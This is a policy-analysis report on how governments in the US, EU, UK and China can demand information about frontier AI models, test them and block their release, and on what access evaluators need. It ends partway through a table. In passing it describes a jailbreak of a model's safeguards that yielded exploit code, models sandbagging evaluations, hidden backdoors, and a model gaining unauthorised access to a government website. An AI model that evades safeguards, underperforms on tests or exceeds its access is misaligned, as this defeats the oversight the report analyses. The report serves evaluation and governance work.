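Spending is probably a better trigger than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would miss such a company even if it trained a very dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large only if it meets both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, so a company with no customers would escape the bill's audits however much it spent.

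Laws that combine a company test with a compute test have a similar weakness. SB 53 would not cover R1, whatever DeepSeek's revenue, because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California can still adjust its rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes which companies to cover as one of the design choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

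A sensible filter would use "or" where these laws use "and". It could cover any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI, any model above a compute threshold, or any model that officials designate because of its capabilities. More companies would have to file paperwork, but a developer could not avoid coverage by staying below just one threshold.

Even a very good compute filter would only determine whom to examine. Training compute could not have settled the close calls on Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, and it can't distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. Those decisions would still require testing the models and their safeguards. From a compute estimate, an assessor could at least learn that a large model was coming, perhaps months before there was anything to test.

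## Whether United States law can compel access to a model

Knowing that a large model is coming doesn't give an assessor the right to examine it. To decide a model's safety level and enforce that decision, an assessor would need the power to demand information about the model, demand the model itself for testing, and stop its release. As of late 2026, no federal law gives anyone all three powers over AI developers. Officials have relied on older laws that Congress wrote to deal with arms production, dishonest businesses and exports.

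| Law | Information | The model itself, for testing | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes: reports, records and sworn testimony | Doubtful: officials can inspect "property", but may not be able to run tests on it | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | No | Possibly, through a compulsory contract | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Yes: written reports and answers | No | No |
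| Federal Trade Commission Act, consumer protection powers | Yes, during an investigation | Doubtful | Only if a court orders it or the company settles |
| Export Control Reform Act | Some, mainly from companies that apply for licences | Not directly, though officials can bargain for it | Yes, but only for foreign nationals |

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could steer industry towards military needs. Section 705 lets the president order any person to supply information, file reports, keep records and give sworn testimony. Officials can also inspect a company's books, premises and property. The government can use these powers only when it needs the information to carry out the Act, but that includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone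 who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

In October 2023, President Biden applied the Act to AI through Executive Order 14110. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to describe their training plans, their protections for the weights, and their red-team results. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had begun to compel these reports.

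In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required developers to report every quarter, including on any large training run they planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. Officials would have learned what developers' own tests had found, but the rule would not have let officials run tests themselves.

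Some critics thought this went beyond the Act, which is meant to ensure that the country can produce what its armed forces need. Commerce replied that the government had to know whether models were safe and reliable before relying on them for defence. This is a reasonable argument for asking about models that the armed forces might use, but it is weaker for a model that worries officials only because criminals might use it.

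No court decided who was right. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule. An assessor that relied on section 705 would therefore need the support of each new president, even if Congress kept the Act in force.

The Act is almost certainly in force until at least 11 December 2026, though Congress has been renewing it for only a few months at a time. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 and Congress revived it that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A December law then extended it to 30 September 2026. A draft stopgap funding bill published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in August included another extension. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, and it runs until 11 December, as Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports.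 The administration was still using the Act in late October, to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

Another lapse might not end the power to demand reports immediately. Section 705 gives the president this power while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, but the Congressional Research Service does not list the section among those exempt from expiry. A developer could therefore argue that the power had expired with the rest of the Act. A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would postpone this problem by extending the Act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

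Officials might try to use section 705 to get the model itself, since its weights are arguably property they can inspect. But the weights are billions of numbers, and reading them reveals very little about what the model can do. An assessor has to run the model, often for weeks on expensive hardware, and a right to inspect property may not include that.

Title I of the Act is a more promising way to get access to the model. It lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, so the government could order testing time on a model much as it orders steel. But Commerce's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, so a developer could say that it doesn't supply anyone with unreleased models that lack safeguards.

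### Reports to the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can also demand information. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order companies to file special reports about their business, conduct and practices, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

The Supreme Court upheld this kind of demand in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), ruling that an agency may ask questions even out of "official curiosity" if it has the authority to ask, the demand is clear enough and the information is relevant. The FTC has already used section 6(b) on AI companies. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025, it asked seven companies how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children.

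The FTC could use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to ask every frontier developer for its capability test results. It could probably do so without the White House approval that agencies need before sending the same questions to ten or more companies, because there are so few frontier developers. But section 6(b) only lets the FTC demand written answers. Until the FTC persuades a court to enforce an order, a company that ignores it pays a few hundred dollars a day, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

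The FTC has stronger tools when it suspects a company of unfair or deceptive practices. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, electronic files, physical objects and testimony. The FTC might argue that a model's weights are electronic files, though it would need the staff and computers to run them. It can also ask a court to stop the practice. In 2021, it reached a settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had built with users' photos.

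Reuters reported in September 2026 that the FTC had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. If this is a general study, the FTC would most naturally use section 6(b) and get written reports. If the FTC suspects the companies of deceiving the public, it can use civil investigative demands and may eventually go to court. Like SB 53's ban on false statements, that route might not cover an honest mistake about a model's safety level.

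### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government has stopped a frontier model once, using export controls. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model with two sets of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

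The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the technique exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

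On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. They take effect immediately and don't require public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, including people in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

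Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Commerce cited two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China. Commerce didn't explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

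The order also gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

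It is unclear who in the government assessed the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's model-testing centre. He did not say that CAISI had tested Amazon's technique before Lutnick signed the letter. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said it didn't need to.

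Anthropic has published more detailed evidence from trying the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders could check it because most of the models were public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

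On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. By then, Anthropic had been working with the government on a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

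If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the order may not have been necessary. CAISI's view would have been more useful on 12 June than at the end of the month.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Whether it was legal depends on what Anthropic exports when someone in another country, or a foreigner in the United States, uses Claude.

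Rozenshtein considers three things that export rules might control, including Fable 5's weights and its answers. The weights are plainly technology, but they stay on servers that Anthropic controls. A ban on exporting them would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees but no ordinary users. Export rules also cover information that people need to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but the vast majority of what Fable 5 writes has nothing to do with cyberattacks.

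The third possibility is that access to the model is itself an export. Commerce needs something like this theory to justify a ban on all foreign users. Commerce would start from the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. It could then argue that access amounts to a release because users can distil the model. Anthropic has complained that foreign companies distil Claude.

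Harvard Law Review's essay makes several objections:

- Users never see the model's weights, design or source code, and Commerce has said that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release.
- Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.
- The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, although skilled engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it. Distillation seems similar.
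- The rules exempt software that is already widely available, which might cover a model open to the public.

Congress also seems to have doubted that Commerce could already restrict remote access. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks it did so because export controls had not traditionally covered online software.

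Commerce's decision to skip an interagency review could also weaken its case in court. Section 4817 requires Commerce to control technologies that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. Even if Kessler is right that an "is informed" letter doesn't need a separate review, a judge could ask whether and when officials had identified hosted AI models through that process.

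These objections make the theory look weak, at least for foreigners inside the United States. A judge would probably be less inclined to accept Commerce's reading of the statute than in the past, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies on what unclear statutes mean. But judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, and the export statute limits which claims they can hear.

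Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The American company, which had built its product on Fable 5, argues among other claims that the government went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court could dismiss the case without deciding whether the order was lawful.

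### What export controls can't do

Export controls let the government stop a release within hours, which none of the other existing laws can do. But the order cut off Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that checked passports could have complied and kept selling to Americans. AI companies now verify the identity of some users before giving them access to advanced cyber or biology capabilities, and the more they do this, the less a similar order would achieve. Such an order also wouldn't stop American employees from training a dangerous model or using it inside the company.

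Congress also did not write the law to grade models. An official who restricts an export has to consider who might receive the technology and what they might do with it. The June letter did not assign Fable 5 or Mythos 5 a level, or specify which test result or safeguard would satisfy the government. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, warns against expecting unbreakable safeguards, because no developer can build them. In a written standard, Commerce would have had to specify how much misuse was tolerable, but it could issue the letter without doing so.

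The order did help the government get access to future models. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff for testing. It had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

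This kind of pressure can get an assessor access to a model, but it isn't a good substitute for a legal right, because the government can ask more of one company than of another. Officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Critics therefore suspected a vendetta. Nobody has proved that, but it is very hard to disprove because the government used a private letter and published no standard.

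### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

Congress could write a better law, but the Constitution would limit it. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector wanted to search the non-public areas of an electrical and plumbing business. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, even though the law expressly allowed inspections without a warrant. But the Court also made these warrants easy to get. An inspector doesn't have to show that the business has probably broken the law, only that he chose it under a reasonable and neutral plan.

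*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on request. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment. The city had to offer that review only to owners who objected.

The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, where owners can't reasonably expect much privacy. In *Patel*, it counted only four: alcohol, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although they have faced regulation for centuries. State laws specific to frontier AI are about a year old, so a court would probably not add it to the list. A federal licensing system might change that if it lasted long enough.

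These cases would not prevent an assessor from testing models. Congress could let the assessor order a developer to provide a model by a certain date and let the developer challenge the order before a judge first. A judge would probably enforce the order if the law clearly authorised it and the demand was reasonable. For surprise visits to a data centre, the assessor could get a warrant under a published inspection plan. Congress could also make testing a condition of releasing a model, as it makes drug companies submit evidence before they sell a new medicine. A developer that didn't want to share a model could keep it off the market, but this condition would not cover models that companies use only internally.

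The demands for information raise a separate problem, because developers may have to reveal trade secrets that count as property under the Fifth Amendment.

### Speech and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies can use it to challenge rules that require them to publish or report information.

The government has the most freedom when it requires businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in their advertisements. Judges are stricter when a law requires a company to give an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a block on a rule requiring online businesses to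 report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the rule probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on what could harm children.

A developer could use the same argument against a law requiring it to write an assessment of its own model's catastrophic risks. The argument would be weaker than NetChoice's, because an explanation of how a model might help to build a weapon has less to do with contested views about what people should read. But the law would be safer from a First Amendment challenge if it asked only for test scores, methods and records and left the conclusions to an external assessor.

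Who announces the level could also matter. In 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, struck down part of a rule that made companies say whether their products had been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a phrase about minerals that fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A rule that made OpenAI describe its own model as too dangerous to release might meet a similar objection. The government could easily avoid it by publishing the level itself.

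Handing a finished model to a tester in private is probably more like producing documents than making a speech. The case is harder if the assessor needs a version of the model without its safeguards. Developers often have one already, but they might have to train a new one. Apple faced a similar demand in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that code is speech and that the government couldn't force it to write any. The FBI then found another way into the phone, and the court never ruled on Apple's argument.

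An order that stops a release raises the opposite concern, that the government may be silencing someone. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. A panel of appeals judges ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. These cases are harder to apply to weights, because nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code. A developer that publishes its weights for other researchers would have a stronger First Amendment claim than one that sells access.

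### What a new statute would have to say

A statute that gave an assessor all three powers should apply whether or not a model is connected to defence production, exports or deception. It should let the assessor demand test results, training records and security plans for any frontier model, including models used only inside a company. It should also set penalties large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unlike the $10,000 fine in section 705.

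The statute should expressly require developers to let the assessor run the model for testing, with and without its safeguards. If the assessor may need a specially trained version, the statute should provide for that explicitly and let the developer take any objection to a judge before it has to pay a penalty. The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed assessors and Gottheimer's NSA review would each provide some of this access.

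The power to stop a release should cover American users as well as foreigners, and internal use if the model is dangerous enough. It also needs a standard linked to the model's safety level. For example, the law could forbid a company to release a model without the safeguards its level requires. An official who blocked a release would then have to identify the level, the evidence for it and the missing safeguard, none of which Lutnick's June letter included.

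If Congress preferred licensed private assessors, it should still leave the binding decision to a public official. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone subsidy programme, partly because the company was subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission. A law under which a private assessor's grade automatically banned a model would be harder to defend.

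Courts would still have to settle several doubts:

- Whether access to a hosted model counts as an export. Legion's lawsuit could answer this if the court doesn't dismiss it first.
- Whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry, which would decide if an assessor could inspect without a warrant.
- Whether the government can make a developer train a version of its model for testing.
- Whether compulsory risk assessments of AI models are factual disclosures or forced opinions.
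- Whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights or answers, and how strong a reason the government would then need to block a release.

Congress could make the first question mostly irrelevant by passing a statute that doesn't rely on exports. The other questions may stay open for years, because courts can rule on them only when someone brings a suitable case. Anthropic could have challenged the order in June, but its models were offline and negotiation was the quicker way to get them back online.

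## What authorities outside the United States can compel

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information about a general-purpose model, test the model and take it off the European market. Neither Congress nor the UK Parliament has passed such a law, and the United Kingdom tests frontier models only with their developers' agreement. China requires companies to assess many public AI services before launch, but mostly for forbidden content.

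American companies build most of the leading models, so foreign authorities also depend on what the US government allows. In September 2026, the White House asked two of these companies not to give British testers new models until American agencies had tested the models.

### The European Commission's powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

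| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do | Known use by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | To check compliance, or when its scientific panel needs the information | Demand documents and answers | First requests in late August 2026 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | None |
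| Measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | When a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a required measure | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission sent two sets of information requests in August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The other covered safety and security, including how developers monitor their models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked what access developers give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators'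 recommendations.

The Commission did not name the recipients. The safety requests followed the summer's security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about those incidents before announcing them publicly, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The companies volunteered those reports, but the Commission can now make formal requests and fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

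If a developer's answers are inadequate, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model. Article 92, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lets it evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its reasons and a deadline, and warn the developer about the fines for refusing.

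Article 92 doesn't mention a model's weights. The Commission could test a model through an API, but the developer would still run the model and might see every test. If the Commission had the weights, it could run the tests on its own computers. A draft of its procedural rules covered weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

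Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may "request" measures from a developer, and it may fine a developer that ignores the request. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. The article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, although a court would expect a ban to be proportionate to the danger.

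The fines are large enough to matter to a big company. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of €600 million. A developer with no sales could pay at most €15 million, which is small for a company that has raised billions from investors.

### One class, and no approval before release

The Commission has strong powers here but doesn't use them to assign safety levels. The AI Act has no levels above its systemic-risk class. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly both belong in that class, and their developers would have the same basic duties.

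The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a scale of safety levels. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define their own risk tiers, mostly in terms of capabilities, and decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although the Commission can challenge the result.

An Article 92 evaluation could go further. If the Commission tested Opus 5.5 and concluded that Anthropic had underestimated the model's ability to help with new biological weapons, it could require safeguards as strong as those Anthropic plans for a CB-2 model. This would have much the same effect as raising the model's safety level, even if the Commission didn't use the term "CB-2".

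But the decision would probably come after release. Signatories of the Code send the Commission a safety report around the time of release and don't have to wait for its approval.

The Commission probably also can't demand access to a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use usually doesn't count as putting a model on the market. But the Commission expects developers of systemic-risk models to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during training. A court might have to decide how far the Commission's power to demand access extends before release.

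### Britain's testers and the White House

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it one would require legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It also cannot impose its decisions on companies, according to the think tank CEPA. Developers kept inviting the institute because of its record of finding weaknesses, but Anthropic stopped inviting it for one model in September.

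Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

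A likely reason, reported by Politico on 24 September, is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

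According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic to Politico, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. The British government played down the effect and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

The official's reason makes some sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because the first government to test it gets a head start on fixing its own systems. The order of testing might not matter much if AISI still received the model well before release, but it matters more if American agencies take most of the available time.

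The White House reversed the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to The Telegraph, as cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but the interruption for Mythos 5.1 had already lasted more than three weeks when Politico published its story.

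Britain has not made access compulsory. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says the government is considering a law on reporting serious AI incidents. Officials could learn of an accident sooner under such a law, but it wouldn't necessarily let AISI test a model before one happened.

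### China's tests before launch

China comes closer to requiring permission before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its public service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have applied this rule broadly to public chatbots.

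The company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, sets out the tests:

- The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as inciting subversion, discrimination, and violating people's privacy. When it tests a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
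- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

The company submits its results to the CAC's local office. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also put questions to the models directly. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing process. Officials can inspect a service later, and the company must then explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. They can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service, and arrange for technical measures against foreign services that don't comply.

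These tests would not show whether a model belonged at CB-2 or Critical. TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons, and to be careful with systems that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no tests or pass marks for these abilities. A model could pass every political test and still be very good at hacking. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

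Some Chinese experts want to go further. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. The report doesn't represent the Chinese government's position, but China already requires assessments before launch, so it could add capability tests more easily than a country that had to create the whole process.

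### Built in one country, assessed in another

A foreign assessor's power comes mainly from control over access to its market. The Commission can threaten to keep a model out of the EU, which matters to a company that wants European customers. But developers can also choose to stay out, and in July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU because the rules were too unpredictable. Such a decision protects Europeans only from dangers from the model's use in Europe.

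Other dangers can reach a country even if the model isn't sold there. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Banning every OpenAI product in Australia would not have prevented this, because the model reached the site over the internet. A sales ban is also hard to enforce once a developer publishes a model's weights. When Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, Italians could still download the model's weights.

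The developer's home government can also obstruct a foreign assessor. The American export order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, so staff at the Commission and AISI could not have used Fable 5 without permission. If the Commission had demanded access under Article 92 during a similar order, Anthropic could have faced a European fine for refusing or American penalties for agreeing. The company might have argued that American law left it no choice, but nobody has tested that argument under the AI Act. The September request created no such direct conflict, because AISI had no legal right to the models.

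Governments could avoid some of these conflicts by sharing test results. An American agency might measure a model's ability to write exploits and give the evidence to its British counterpart, which could then choose its own safety level for the model. Developers would have fewer tests to support and fewer copies of dangerous models to protect. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also recommend that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence.

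The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a country might still want to run its own tests. Aviation authorities around the world had relied heavily on the FAA's certification. After the second crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and the EU's regulator later carried out its own test flights before letting it return to service. Both needed experts who could question the American assessment. Many countries would struggle to do the same for AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions.

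Sharing results also wouldn't give foreign assessors access to a model that an American developer uses only internally. The United States could require that access directly. The EU could try to get it indirectly, by amending the AI Act to bar a company from selling any of its models in Europe unless it let the Commission test its most capable internal ones. That would give developers a strong reason to cooperate but also make a dispute with Washington more likely.

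## What an assessor must be able to see and test

An assessor with a legal right to access a model still has to find out what it can do. If the model breaks out of a browser during a test, that is fairly conclusive evidence that it has the ability. Failing to break out is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model may have refused, lacked a tool, run out of time or deliberately done badly. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the model gets a safety level that is too low and safeguards that are too weak.

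UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. AISI said even these tests showed only the model's minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### From the finished product to the model's internals

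*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an evaluator can do with a model from what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and describes four depths of access to the model.

An assessor without early access can test only the product that customers use. The product's guardrails hide some of what the model can do, and request limits may leave the assessor with too few results to draw a conclusion.

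With black-box access, the assessor can send prompts to the model and read its answers before release. This access can also include the raw chain of thought, checkpoints (versions saved during training), a "helpful-only" version that the developer never trained to refuse, and a way to switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. An assessor with these is much less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

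Black-box results depend on finding the right prompts and taking enough samples. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an assessor who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. The assessor can use them to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box access also allows fine-tuning on the assessor's own data, which can bring out abilities that prompting misses.

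Fine-tuning is particularly useful against sandbagging. In 2025, AISI compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in a game where one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Methods that used only the models' answers did badly, because a sandbagging model can imitate a weaker one. Training a model on a correct example of the task restored its full performance, though this sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

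White-box access lets the assessor read and change activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) and use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. The assessor could look for internal signs of deception, or disturb the network to see whether a hidden ability appears. Such tests should give the most accurate results, but the evidence for this comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such tests on a closed model.

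The developer can also supply four kinds of information that make test results easier to interpret:

- **Training data.** A poor score in virology is more believable if the developer removed most virology from the data.
- **Deployment settings.** The assessor needs to know which tools and permissions the released model will have, because these affect what it can do.
- **Internal test results.** Full transcripts can show that a model failed because of a badly designed test.
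- **Safeguard details.** Filter thresholds and error rates show where an attacker might get through.

Information can't fully replace access to the model. A backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) may be very hard to find by sending prompts, even if the assessor has the entire training dataset.

### Which access supports which decision

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each with a minimum testing period. The last column of the table applies their suggestions to safety levels.

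| Level | What the assessor gets | Errors it removes | Decisions it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
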